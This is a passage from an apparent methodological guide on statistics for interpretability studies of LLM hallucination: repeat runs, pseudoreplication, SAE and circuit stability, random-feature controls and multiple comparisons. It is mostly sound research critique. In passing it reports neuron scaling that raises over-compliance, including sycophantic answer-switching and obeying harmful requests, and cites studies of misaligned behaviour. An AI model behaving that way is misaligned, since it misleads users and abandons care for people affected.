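B is the variance between questions, which differ in difficulty. W is the variance between answers to the same question. Sampling more answers per question reduces only the W part, while adding more questions reduces both parts.

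For the median model, W was about a third of B, because most models solved about 80% of the problems either every time or never. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14%, while five times as many problems would have narrowed it by 55%. Repeats would probably help more at temperatures above the 0.3 that Zhou and colleagues used for most models.

Repeats also help more when two versions of a model answer the same questions, because most of the variation in question difficulty cancels. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that text sampling usually added more noise to the difference in their scores than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of two models at about 50% accuracy needs a gap of 11 points to be significant. Pairing lowers that to 8 points,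 and pairing with many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

These calculations assume that the two models are fixed. With a feature intervention, the researcher also had to find the feature, and a second search might find a different one. If the researcher repeats the whole search several times, the variance of the average reduction has three parts:

variance = B / questions + W / answer pairs + F / fits

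B and W now refer to the paired difference, and F is the variance of the true effect between fits. In the earlier example, an intervention fixed 35 of 500 answers and broke 15. Suppose that half of the variance of the paired difference comes from the questions and half from text sampling, and that the true effect has a standard deviation of 2 points between fits.

| Design | Answer pairs | Standard error |
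|---|---|---|
| One fit, 500 questions | 500 | 2.4 points |
| One fit, 500 questions, five answers each | 2,500 | 2.3 points |
| One fit, 2,500 questions | 2,500 | 2.1 points |
| Five fits, the same 500 questions | 2,500 | 1.4 points |
| Five fits, 500 new questions each | 2,500 | 1.1 points |

With one fit, the standard error can't fall below 2 points, however many questions the researcher adds. This limit matters for a claim that a method reduces hallucination. If the claim is only about a particular steering vector, which anyone can download and use, F doesn't apply.

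### Repeated answers and overlapping training sets

Counting five answers to one question as if they were answers to five different questions is a mistake called pseudoreplication, a term from ecology. It is common in biology too. *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) surveyed animal experiments that treated the parents and measured the effect on their offspring, and found that pseudoreplication inflated the sample size in 46% of them.

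The error is larger when the repeated answers are more similar. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the correlation between runs on the same problem was 0.74 for the median model. Five runs on 99 problems give 495 results, but the clustering formula makes these equivalent to only 495 / (1 + 4 × 0.74), or about 125, independent results. An interval that treats all 495 as independent is about half as wide as it should be.

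Miller recommends averaging the answers to each question before calculating the standard error. Answers to paraphrases of the same question need to be averaged together too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of features linked to harmful behaviour, groups each prompt with its paraphrases and all the answers to them, which reduces 195 prompts to 75 groups.

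Cross-validation creates a less obvious form of the problem. The researcher divides the data into, say, five folds, trains a probe on four of them, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each fold has been the test set. The probes share most of their training data, so the five results are not five independent experiments.

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) used this procedure on 500 trivia questions and seven models with between 117 million and 7 billion parameters. They tested whether a probe detects a wrong answer better before the model starts writing or four tokens in. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that the probe gives a random wrong answer a higher score than a random right one. For Pythia-1.4B, AUC fell from 0.663 before the answer to 0.580 four tokens in. For Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 0.630 to 0.601. A t-test on the five differences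 for each model gave p-values of 0.012 and 0.038.

A t-test assumes that the five differences are independent. But each probe trained on 400 questions, and any two probes shared 300 of those questions. A common correction for overlapping training sets, which Nadeau and Bengio proposed in 2003, would raise the p-values to about 0.04 and 0.11. Roy and colleagues also say that the Pythia result is still significant after a correction for testing seven models. It isn't, because the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.05 / 7, or about 0.007.

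In the same study, Roy and colleagues steered each model by taking the difference between its average activations for right and wrong answers and adding it, at one layer, to the activations just before the answer. They tried six strengths, three in each direction. Steering corrected none of the wrong answers in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

This result does not contradict studies that reduce hallucination by making a model abstain, because a refusal would not count as a correction here. The complete absence of corrections is still surprising. Qwen2.5-7B gave about 180 wrong answers, and Roy and colleagues found no corrections even when they sampled the text at a temperature of 0.7, although resampling alone would normally correct a few. They don't report how many outputs changed under steering or how many right answers became wrong, so a fault in the steering code or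 the scoring remains possible.

### Hallucination neurons, refitted

In September 2026, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues re-examined the H-Neurons result in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. They used Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of it, with questions from TriviaQA (general trivia), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (web searches). They sampled ten answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model got right all ten times or never.

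They then fitted sparse probes, which give most neurons a weight of exactly zero. Each probe kept between two and nine of the 348,160 neurons. The probes detected hallucination well on BioASQ, with AUCs of 0.97 for Gemma and 0.96 for MedGemma, but poorly on NQ-Open, with AUCs of 0.63 and 0.61.

Cavus and colleagues tested whether these neurons affect the answers by switching them off or doubling their activity on 500 questions, with five seeds. The table shows the share of answers their judge marked correct.

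| | Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | MedGemma 4B, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons changed | 9 | 7 |
| Unchanged model | 0.496 | 0.486 |
| Neurons switched off | 0.472 | 0.477 |
| Neurons doubled | 0.490 | 0.467 |
| "Random baseline" | 0.482 | 0.504 |
| McNemar p-value, off against unchanged | below 0.001 | 0.026 |

Switching off the supposed hallucination neurons therefore made the models slightly less accurate. This doesn't show that the models hallucinated more, because the judge also counts refusals as incorrect. If the neurons make a model more likely to guess instead of refusing, switching them off could lower both accuracy and hallucination, and we can't tell from the table whether this happened.

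The p-values are also smaller than one would expect from 500 questions. For MedGemma, a fall of 0.9 points is four or five answers. If five answers went from right to wrong and none went the other way, the exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.06. The normal approximation would give 0.025, but switching off the neurons is unlikely to have corrected no answers. More probably, Cavus and colleagues pooled the five seeds into 2,500 pairs. The fall is then about 22 answers, and a p-value of 0.026 corresponds to roughly 62 answers going from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right.

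Pooling the seeds is sound only if each one was run on new questions. In that case, chance alone would make accuracy vary between seeds by about 2.2 points (√(0.25 / 500)). The study reports variation of only 0.3 to 0.4 points for Gemma and 0.8 to 0.9 for MedGemma. If these are standard deviations, most of the questions must have been the same across seeds. If they are standard errors, the MedGemma figures would be consistent with new questions for each seed, but the Gemma figures would still be too small.

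With repeated questions, a correlation of just over 0.07 between a question's five results would raise MedGemma's p-value above 0.05. A correlation of 0.3 would raise it to 0.13, but the Gemma result would still be significant.

Cavus and colleagues don't say what the numbers in the "random baseline" row are. They are much more likely to be accuracies than p-values, since they are close to the other accuracies and the control is described as switching off random neurons in the same layers. If they were p-values, they would mean that switching off random neurons made no significant difference. If they are accuracies, random neurons account for 1.4 of Gemma's 2.4 points. For MedGemma, switching off random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the size of the effect that Cavus and colleagues call significant. This is weak support for their statement that random neurons don't reproduce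 the effects.

Their evidence on which neurons the probe selects is more informative. They refitted the probe for Gemma on five bootstrap samples of the training data and measured the overlap between selections with the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons two selections share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. They also fitted a dense probe, which spreads its weight over many neurons, and checked whether its top-ranked neurons were the same.

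| Questions | Neurons selected | Jaccard index between refits | Also ranked top by the dense probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 0.47 | 1 of 10 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 0.69 | 2 of 8 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 0.45 | 0 of 4 |

For two sets of ten neurons, an index of 0.47 means that they share about six. The sets probably differ because 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe left out. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, a sparse probe picks one almost arbitrarily, and a small change in the data can change which one it picks.

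The hallucination signal is more stable than the list of selected neurons. No neuron appeared in all three Gemma selections, but the probe trained on TriviaQA reached an AUC of 0.87 on BioASQ. A researcher can therefore have a good hallucination detector without having found a definitive set of hallucination neurons.

### Do SAE units and circuits recur?

Training an SAE adds more randomness, because it starts from random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in these starting weights. They paired up the units of two SAEs and counted a unit as shared if its weights had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Only 30% of units were shared between SAEs with 131,000 units trained on Llama 3 8B, and 42% between SAEs with 32,768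 units trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the units in any one had no match in the other eight.

A unit with a clear interpretation may not recur. One unmatched unit responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatic description predicted its activity well.

TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of units active, agreed less across seeds than an older type that penalises total activity. Comparing SAEs within a published collection can make features look more reproducible than they are, because the SAEs may share a seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, the collection Ferrando and colleagues used for Gemma 2, started from the same seed.

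Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, a small, old model, and found that a unit reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs on average. Their matching rule was looser, since it compared only the directions that units write to the model and let several units share one match. Most units reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. Removing the unstable units harmed the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

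Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable units together cover much the same region of activation space in every SAE, though each SAE divides that region differently. An intervention might therefore work with every SAE even if the unit it uses appears in only one. To test this, a researcher can train two or three more SAEs, repeat the selection and steering with each, and compare both the selected units and the reductions in hallucination.

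The same problem affects research on circuits, the small networks of connections that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) repeated the search for circuits on 100 bootstrap samples for each of three simple language tasks, in GPT-2 and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. The average Jaccard index was 0.56. In one case, changing two technical settings produced a circuit with an index of only 0.09 when compared with the typical one.

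Part of the cause is that a connection's effect varies between inputs. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effects exactly in GPT-2, the standard deviation was often about half the mean. With a faster approximation, it was often larger than the mean.

They suggest at least 100 bootstrap samples and a Jaccard index above 0.8 before calling a circuit stable, and stress that the threshold is tentative. Cavus and colleagues used only five samples, and the neurons in their study had an index below 0.8. However, the bootstrap may understate stability. Circuits found in newly generated datasets agreed better, with an index of 0.79, perhaps because a bootstrap sample repeats some examples and leaves out more than a third of the original ones.

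### The noise floor of training

When an intervention involves training the model, the result also depends on the training seed. The variation between training runs that differ only in their seed is called the noise floor. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, discovered its importance late in a project to make models reason in Greek. They had spent weeks interpreting small accuracy differences between training recipes before they trained one model, based on Alibaba's Qwen3.6, three times with the same recipe and data.

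Its scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The range of 7.7 points was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured. They calculated that, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 training runs for each recipe, and confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40.

Much of the drop in the worst run may have been due to formatting. That model failed to write the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. Other measures barely changed, and all three models reasoned almost entirely in Greek. A noise floor for accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the noise floor for hallucination, which a researcher has to measure separately.

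The reductions from Prasad and colleagues' three training seeds had a standard deviation of 1 point. With only three runs, the true standard deviation could be as high as 6 points, but that is still far too small to account for a 58% reduction. The advantage of reinforcement learning over fine-tuning is less certain because the fine-tuned model had only one seed.

### How many runs to make and how to report them

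For text sampling, Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three answers per question. This is enough to estimate B and W and decide whether more repeats are worthwhile. For a paired comparison, the researcher should estimate B and W from the paired differences rather than from each version's score.

The number of complete refits matters more. A refit should repeat every step that could have gone differently, including splitting the data, fitting the SAE or probe, and choosing the feature and strength. With three refits, the true standard deviation could be 0.5 to 6.3 times the observed one. With five, the range is 0.6 to 2.9, and with ten it is 0.7 to 1.8. Five is a reasonable minimum when each refit takes minutes or hours, as it does for most probes. Ten or more are better if the effect is about as large as the variation between fits.

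Suppose five refits reduce hallucination by 6, 3, 5, 1 and 5 points. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2. The 95% confidence interval is 4 ± 2.78 × 2 / √5, or 1.5 to 6.5 points, where 2.78 is the multiplier from the t-distribution for five results. With three refits and the same mean and standard deviation, the multiplier is 4.30 and the interval runs from −1 to 9. These intervals account for variation from the choice of questions only if each refit has its own test questions. They are also too narrow if the refits share training data, as cross-validation folds do.

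Few laboratories can afford ten training runs of a large model. A study with only one or two runs can still report a large reduction in hallucination, but it shouldn't rank recipes that differ by a few points.

The report should give the result of every run, their mean and their standard deviation, and state what the seed changed and whether the test questions stayed the same. For a selected set of neurons or SAE units, it should also give how much the set overlaps between refits. Reporting only the best run can be very misleading. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a version of the open model OLMo 2 on arithmetic with random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are right. Accuracy started at 13.5% and rose by an average of 4.5 points across 16 runs, but the best run reached 80%.

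## Whether the chosen feature causes the change

A reduction in hallucination can be real, large and repeatable even if the chosen feature has little to do with it. Control interventions show how much of the reduction researchers can attribute to that feature.

### The effect specific to a feature

The effect specific to a feature is the change it produces minus the average change from matched controls:

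specific effect = (baseline rate − rate with chosen feature) − (baseline rate − average rate with controls)

Suppose a model hallucinates on 40% of questions, amplifying the chosen feature lowers this to 30%, and amplifying random features lowers it to 37% on average. The total effect is 10 points. Amplifying random features produces a 3-point drop, so the specific effect of the chosen feature is 7 points. When Park and colleagues steered LLaVA-1.6, CHAIR_S fell by 9.8 points with the chosen unit and by 0.2 with random ones, so nearly all of the effect was specific to the chosen unit.

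The baseline cancels out of this formula, leaving only the gap between the controls and the chosen feature. A specific effect of 7 points could also occur if intervening on the chosen feature leaves the hallucination rate at 40% and intervening on random features raises it to 47%. A study therefore has to report the rates for the baseline, the chosen feature and the controls.

### What each control rules out

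| Control | What the researcher does | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Zero strength | Runs the intervention code with the strength set to zero | The software changes the output by itself |
| Random neurons | Changes equally many other neurons in the same layers | Any disturbance of those layers would do |
| Random directions | Adds random vectors of the same length | Any push of that size would do |
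| Matched features | Changes features that are as active as the chosen one, or closely correlated with it | Any active feature, or any of its neighbours, would do |
| Shuffled labels | Repeats the selection with the true and false labels mixed up | The selection method finds features in noise |
| Random network | Repeats the analysis on a network with random weights | The method finds such features in any network |

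The zero-strength control should reproduce the baseline, apart from rounding errors. This control matters most for SAEs, because converting activations into units and back loses some information. A study that compares a steered SAE with the untouched model measures the combined effect of the steering and this loss.

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, specifies how to apply the random-neuron control to attention heads, the components that draw on earlier tokens. The random set has the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen set and shares none with it. Xu also removes every head in those layers to see how much of the layers' total effect the chosen heads account for. In one small model trained to recall a code word, removing four chosen heads cut accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while removing four random heads from the same layer left it unchanged.

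Random directions are often too weak a control. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector has almost no overlap with any direction that the model uses, so it may have little effect on later layers. When Ong and colleagues added random directions, for example, the behaviour scores hardly changed. A direction for an unrelated concept, found by the same method, is a stricter control. O'Brien and colleagues used this kind of control when they amplified a Western philosophy unit, which damaged the model about as much as amplifying the refusal unit did.

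Random SAE units have a similar weakness as controls when the intervention switches units off. In the Whisper SAE that Aparin and colleagues used, fewer than 1% of the units are active at a time, so a random unit is usually off already and switching it off does nothing. A fair control would use units that are active about as often and as strongly as the chosen ones.

The strictest comparison is with features that correlate with the chosen ones. Most of the neurons that Cavus and colleagues selected were closely correlated with a neuron that the probe left out. If suppressing those omitted neurons reduces hallucination just as much, the effect belongs to the whole correlated group and is not specific to the selected neurons.

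### From random draws to a p-value

Testing only one random set of neurons doesn't show how much the effects of random sets vary. Suppose those effects have a standard deviation of 3 points. Two random sets will then typically differ by about 4 points (3 × √2). If the chosen set beats a single random set by 4 points on 500 questions, with a paired standard error of 1.4 points, McNemar's test will be clearly significant. The test correctly detects a difference between the two sets' effects, but it would often detect one between two random sets too.

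The remedy is to draw many random sets and compare the chosen one with all of them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the standard formula:

p = (1 + number of random draws with an effect at least as large) / (1 + number of random draws)

The added 1 counts the chosen set itself. If that set were no different from the random sets, it would be equally likely to have any rank among them, so with 20 random draws it would rank first 1 time in 21. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 0.048 with 20 draws and 0.0099 with 100. With the five random units in the study by Park and colleagues, it is 0.17, however large the gap.

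Researchers who draw only a few random sets often report how many standard deviations separate the chosen set's effect from the random average. This assumes that the random effects follow a normal distribution, and it exaggerates the evidence if they treat the estimated standard deviation as exact. Under a normal distribution, four standard deviations correspond to a two-sided p-value of 0.00006. If the standard deviation is estimated from ten draws, the t-distribution gives about 0.004.

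A plot can show the same comparison. In a study of SAE units that affect misaligned behaviour, OpenAI drew a grey band for the typical range of effects from random units, so readers can see which chosen units have effects outside that range.

### What the original H-Neurons study found

Much of the recent work on hallucination neurons follows *H-Neurons*, by Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025). They asked six open models trivia questions ten times each and, for each model, kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong without refusing. They measured each neuron's share of its layer's output while the model was writing the answer itself, leaving out filler such as "The answer is", and fitted a sparse probe to these shares. The H-Neurons are the neurons with positive weights, which contribute more when the answer is false. They make up less than 0.1% of all neurons, with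 about 35 in Gemma 3 4B.

In the detection test on new trivia answers, half of them false, probes using H-Neurons were right 70% to 84% of the time, depending on the model. Control probes using the same number of random neurons were right 56% to 68% of the time.

In their causal experiments, Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of the H-Neurons by factors from 0 to 3. They predicted that this would affect over-compliance, a tendency to go along with the user at the expense of truth or safety. To test this, they measured how often the model accepted a false premise, followed a misleading passage, abandoned a correct answer when the user doubted it, and obeyed a harmful request. Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor, by an average of about 3 percentage points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the larger ones. Switching the neurons off lowers the factor from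 1 to 0, so if the trend were linear, it would reduce compliance by only two or three percentage points.

These experiments don't measure hallucination on ordinary factual questions. Accepting a false premise comes close, since a model that describes a cat's feathers is inventing facts. But following a misleading passage is faithful to the source, and a researcher studying summarisation might want the model to do it. Gao and colleagues also don't report scaling random neurons as a control, so scaling any neurons by the same amount could produce part of the effect. They write that simple suppression or amplification is "insufficient for effective control".

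Nguyen repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 4B and also found that the neurons affect over-compliance. On harmful requests, however, the intervention made harmful replies worse but not more frequent, with fewer disclaimers and the harmful content nearer the start. Gao and colleagues cut off replies to these requests at 256 tokens, so their count of harmful replies may partly reflect how soon the harmful content appears.

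### Detection without control in medical models

In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) examined whether neurons that detect hallucination can also be used to reduce it. They tested three medical models and the general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of medical questions. Two sets come from medical exams, and the other two, the labelled and artificial versions of PubMedQA, contain questions about research papers. They used a probe to predict, from one layer's activations just before the answer, whether the answer would be wrong.

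The AUC ranged from 0.77 to 0.86. Choosing the best neurons helped only when the probe used fewer than about 50. A probe on 500 random neurons did almost as well as the best probe, and it did better than a probe on the whole layer in every model. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' results, since their probes used very few neurons in some models.

Vankadaru and colleagues conclude that the hallucination signal is spread over many neurons. But much of what the probe detects may be the type of question. The medical models got 57% to 75% of the exam questions wrong, but only 4% to 7% of those in the artificial PubMedQA set. A classifier that knew only which set a question came from could therefore do well on the combined data. The counts in their appendix make it possible to calculate its AUC:

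| Model | Probe | 500 random neurons | Question set alone | Probe within one exam set (MedQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Meditron 7B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| PMC-LLaMA 7B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.79 |

For PMC-LLaMA, predicting from the question set alone works almost as well as using the probe. Within MedQA, which supplies about half of the questions, the probes for Meditron and PMC-LLaMA do only slightly better than guessing. Llama's probe still works on MedQA, so it does detect something about the answer.

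Vankadaru and colleagues steered with the highest-contributing neurons, with the main direction of variation in the activations, and with the difference between average activations for right and wrong answers. They tested on the 20% of questions they had not used to find these targets. As controls, they steered with random neurons, with unrelated directions, and at zero strength.

The swing, a measure of how much an intervention changed the output, was 0.012 for the selected neurons and 0.008 for random ones. The specific effect was 0.0042, with a 95% interval from −0.0002 to 0.0096. If the swing is a change in the share of correct answers, as seems likely, the interval excludes an average advantage over random neurons of more than about 1 percentage point. A non-significant p-value alone would not provide that limit.

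McNemar tests also compared steering with the control for each of the 16 combinations of model and question set. None was significant after a Holm correction, which makes the threshold stricter when there are many tests. Some of these tests had almost no chance of reaching significance. For Llama on the artificial PubMedQA set, the test questions included only about 18 wrong answers. With 16 tests, the smallest p-value has to be below about 0.003, so steering would have had to beat the control on at least ten questions and lose on none. The MedQA tests, with about 2,000 questions each, could have detected a difference of about 2 percentage points if steering and the control disagreed on 5% of the questions.

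A weak intervention could also explain the null result. Vankadaru and colleagues reply that accuracy stayed flat as they increased the strength. But a strong enough push in almost any direction ruins a model's answers, so the flat accuracy suggests that they tested only mild strengths. A positive control, such as a strength at which many answers change, would have shown that the intervention could affect the model.

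Even a strong intervention might not have made the answers correct. A feature can correlate with hallucination without causing it, in which case changing the feature won't correct the answers. Or the feature may reflect that the model lacks the relevant knowledge, which steering can't supply. A feature that reflects missing knowledge could still help the model decide when to abstain, but a test that counts only correct answers wouldn't detect this.

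How researchers select features may also matter. OpenAI chose one set of SAE units by how much their activity differed between two models, and another by attribution, which estimates how much each unit contributes to the output. More of the top 100 units chosen by attribution could steer the model, and their average effect was larger. The study was about misalignment, but researchers could easily make the same comparison for hallucination.

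### Neurons linked to false citations

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) report a more positive result in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*. They asked Qwen2.5-32B to list academic references from memory, then checked the title, authors, year, venue and DOI (a permanent identifier) of each. Probes trained on one field performed close to chance on the others, so they looked for separate neurons for each field.

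To select neurons, they fitted a sparse probe to 20 random halves of the data and kept only the neurons that it selected in more than 60% of the fits. When they shuffled the labels and repeated the whole procedure, no neuron passed, so the original selection is unlikely to be due to noise.

They then switched off the neurons for each field and had the model write new references. As a control, they ran five trials in which they switched off the same number of random neurons. The table shows the percentage of references in which each field was correct.

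| Field | Neurons | Baseline | Field's own neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 224 | 76.3 | 82.8 | 59.9 |
| Authors | 78 | 17.5 | 23.7 | 15.3 |
| Year | 129 | 48.5 | 46.5 | 40.8 |
| Venue | 51 | 41.2 | 35.1 | 35.2 |
| DOI | 30 | 54.6 | 55.2 | 49.1 |

The specific effect averages 8.6 points across the five fields, but most of it comes from the harm done by switching off random neurons. On average, switching off a field's own neurons raised accuracy 1 point above the baseline, while switching off random ones lowered it by 7.6 points. On titles, switching off random neurons lowered accuracy by 16 points, which is odd because only a few hundred of the model's 1.77 million neurons were removed. One random draw might have included a neuron that the model depends on. Chen and colleagues report only the average of the five trials, but the individual results would show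 whether this happened.

The gains over the baseline for titles and authors are about 6 points each. The test covered about 100 references on ten topics, so the standard error of each gain is also about 6 points, even without allowing for similarity among references on the same topic.

The other fields' neurons provide a further control. Switching off the year neurons raised author accuracy to 23.2%, and amplifying the DOI neurons fourfold raised it to 23.7%, the same as switching off the author neurons. The gain for authors therefore doesn't look specific to the author neurons. There is better evidence that the gain for titles is specific to the title neurons, because switching off another field's neurons never raised title accuracy above 78%.

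When Chen and colleagues amplified a field's own neurons fourfold, that field's accuracy fell in every case, with title accuracy dropping to 4.7%. But amplifying the title neurons also lowered accuracy in all the other fields, and no reference had the right authors, which suggests general disruption. The evidence that the chosen neurons caused the change would be stronger if the team had also amplified random neurons.

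They calculate their p-values using the five fields as the sample, so the one-sided p-value can't be lower than 1/32, or 0.031, even if all five change in the same direction. They report 0.031 for amplification and 0.062 for the comparison between chosen and random neurons. Testing many more topics and comparing results topic by topic would be far more informative.

The study offers some support for suppressing the title neurons, but it isn't strong evidence against the null result in the medical models. It also overstates the findings of the earlier paper, *H-Neurons*. It claims that *H-Neurons* showed suppression reduces errors in factual question answering, but the causal results in that paper are about over-compliance.

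### When the chosen features beat random ones and make the model worse

In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino followed up Ferrando and colleagues' work on entity features using a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. The best single SAE unit separated known from unknown entities with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.89 for an ordinary probe. Steering with that unit did not change whether the model refused the right questions.

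Vicentino then switched off the top 200 units, about 0.3% of the SAE. A language model judged 77% of the answers about known entities wrong, up from 62%, and 0% correct, down from 8%. Taken alone, the comparison with random units would look like a clear success, because the effect was 4 to 8 standard deviations larger than that of switching off 200 random units.

The remaining replies, presumably mostly refusals, fell from 30% to 23%. The model had replaced both refusals and correct answers with false ones. It would still seem better calibrated to anyone who counted only refusals, because it refused less often when asked about things it knows.

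The model answered only 8% of questions about "known" entities correctly, so it may not know much about them, or the test may have been faulty. The percentages are also consistent with a test of as few as 13 questions, in which case the fall from 8% to 0% would mean the model lost one correct answer. Even so, the example shows why beating a control is necessary but not sufficient to show that a feature controls hallucination.

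A control that intervenes on random features is necessary because, if it reduces hallucination just as much, the reduction is no evidence that the chosen features matter. It isn't sufficient because it only shows that the chosen features affect the measured outcome more than random ones do, and that effect may be harmful. For example, removing units that help a model recognise entities should damage its answers about entities, so these units should have a larger effect than random units whether or not they can be used to reduce hallucination.

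The number of standard deviations can also be large because the control is weak. A random 0.3% of an SAE's units will contain, on average, 0.3% of the units active on any token. If 100 units are normally active, that is an average of 0.3 active units per set, so most random sets will change nothing on most tokens. Their effects will be small and nearly identical, and even a modest effect will be many standard deviations from their mean. Random sets matched for activity would give a wider and fairer null distribution.

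Before concluding that intervening on a feature reduces hallucination, a reader should check that it lowers the rate of wrong answers below both the baseline and the matched controls, and that the study counts correct, wrong and declined answers separately.

### Testing the method on a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain areas whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it didn't correct for the number of brain locations tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, because probes, SAEs and even some causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

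The paper recommends that researchers treat explanations as statistical estimates, report their uncertainty and check whether the evidence supports only one explanation. It also recommends testing findings against a computational null model, a version of the network that lacks the proposed mechanism. The researcher runs the whole analysis on many such versions and calculates a p-value with the formula above. In one experiment, probes read the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of BERT, an older language model. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The words of a review already carry much of its sentiment, and random layers preserve some of that information.

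The test can also confirm a finding. In a small model called Pythia 160M, probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names. A probe on the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens before the first layer, explained about 45% of the variation in location. After the random layers, this fell to about 38%. Probes on the trained model's final layers did better than those on the random layers by about 25 standard deviations, so training had added some information about geography.

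For hallucination, this null model can test detection but not steering, because a network with random weights doesn't produce answers that can be marked true or false. The researcher would take the questions and labels from the trained model, feed the same text to copies with random weights, and fit a probe to each. Random layers should preserve some of the difference between an exam question and one about a research paper, so these probes would probably score well above 0.5 on the combined medical questions. The useful measure is therefore how much better the trained model's probe scores than they do.

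*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also responds to researchers who expect better methods to fix these failures one by one. It argues that many of the fixes so far, including random baselines and limits on probe complexity, are statistical remedies, though not described that way, and that recognising them as such would help researchers apply them consistently.

Even if a network implements one particular algorithm, as some believe, the evidence often can't single it out. Suppose two internal units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Removing either unit alone changes nothing, because the other still copies the input. An explanation that uses only A fits as well as one that uses only B or both. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, since A and B are equally simple. But setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which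 an explanation using only B can't account for.

Switching off a set of neurons may have no effect because other neurons do the same job, so a study should also amplify the original set before concluding that it plays no part.

Another group would treat explanations as descriptive statistics that make no causal claims. The paper accepts this for descriptions of what a network does, but points out that many claims in the field are about what would happen under an intervention, such as the claim that a component carries out a certain step. The claim that a neuron causes hallucinations is also of this kind.

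Engineers who judge an explanation by its usefulness raise the most serious objection here. The reply is that a benchmark result without a null model or a measure of uncertainty can still be spurious. That is right about uncertainty, but it doesn't show that an engineer needs to make a comparison with a random network. An intervention is worth using if it lowers the rate of false answers on new questions, beats simpler methods and leaves other abilities intact, even if random features would have worked too. Researchers need the controls when they claim to have found the cause, or when they rely on that explanation to predict how the intervention will work elsewhere.

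The controls are rarely too much work to include. Shuffling labels or replacing the weights of one block of layers requires no retraining, and 20 random draws are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05. However, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from the controls, since that work generates hypotheses instead of testing them.

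## Searching many features and testing the winner on new data

A sparse autoencoder has thousands of units, and a researcher can steer with any of them at several layers and strengths. The more interventions a researcher tries, the better the best one will look, even if none of them works.

### Counting the comparisons

Suppose a researcher takes the five highest-scoring units in each of ten layers and steers with each one at four strengths, for a total of 200 interventions. With two prompt wordings and three measures of hallucination, there are 1,200 results, and the paper may report only the best. Many of the results are correlated, such as those for the same unit at similar strengths, so the best one is less likely to look good by chance than the best of 1,200 separate experiments. It is still far more likely to do so than the result of the single comparison that an ordinary p-value assumes.

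Checking the results repeatedly during a test also adds comparisons. Suppose an intervention has no effect, and a researcher tests it on up to 500 questions, checking the p-value after every 100 and stopping as soon as it drops below 0.05. The chance of a false positive is then about 14% instead of 5%. With ten evenly spaced checks, it is about 19%.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes using confidence sequences in experiments that intervene on a model's internals. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, built so that there is a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value. The researcher can therefore check the result after every question and stop at any point, but each interval is wider than an ordinary confidence interval. In Asiaee's experiments, sequences that adapt to the variance of the data needed 10 to 30 times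 less testing to reach a conclusion than simpler ones.

### The bias of picking the best

Suppose a researcher tries 100 independent interventions on 500 questions. None has a real effect, but each changes 10% of the labels at random. The measured reductions then scatter around zero with a standard deviation equal to the paired standard error, √(0.1 / 500), or 1.4 points. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of these useless interventions should show a reduction of about 3.5 points.

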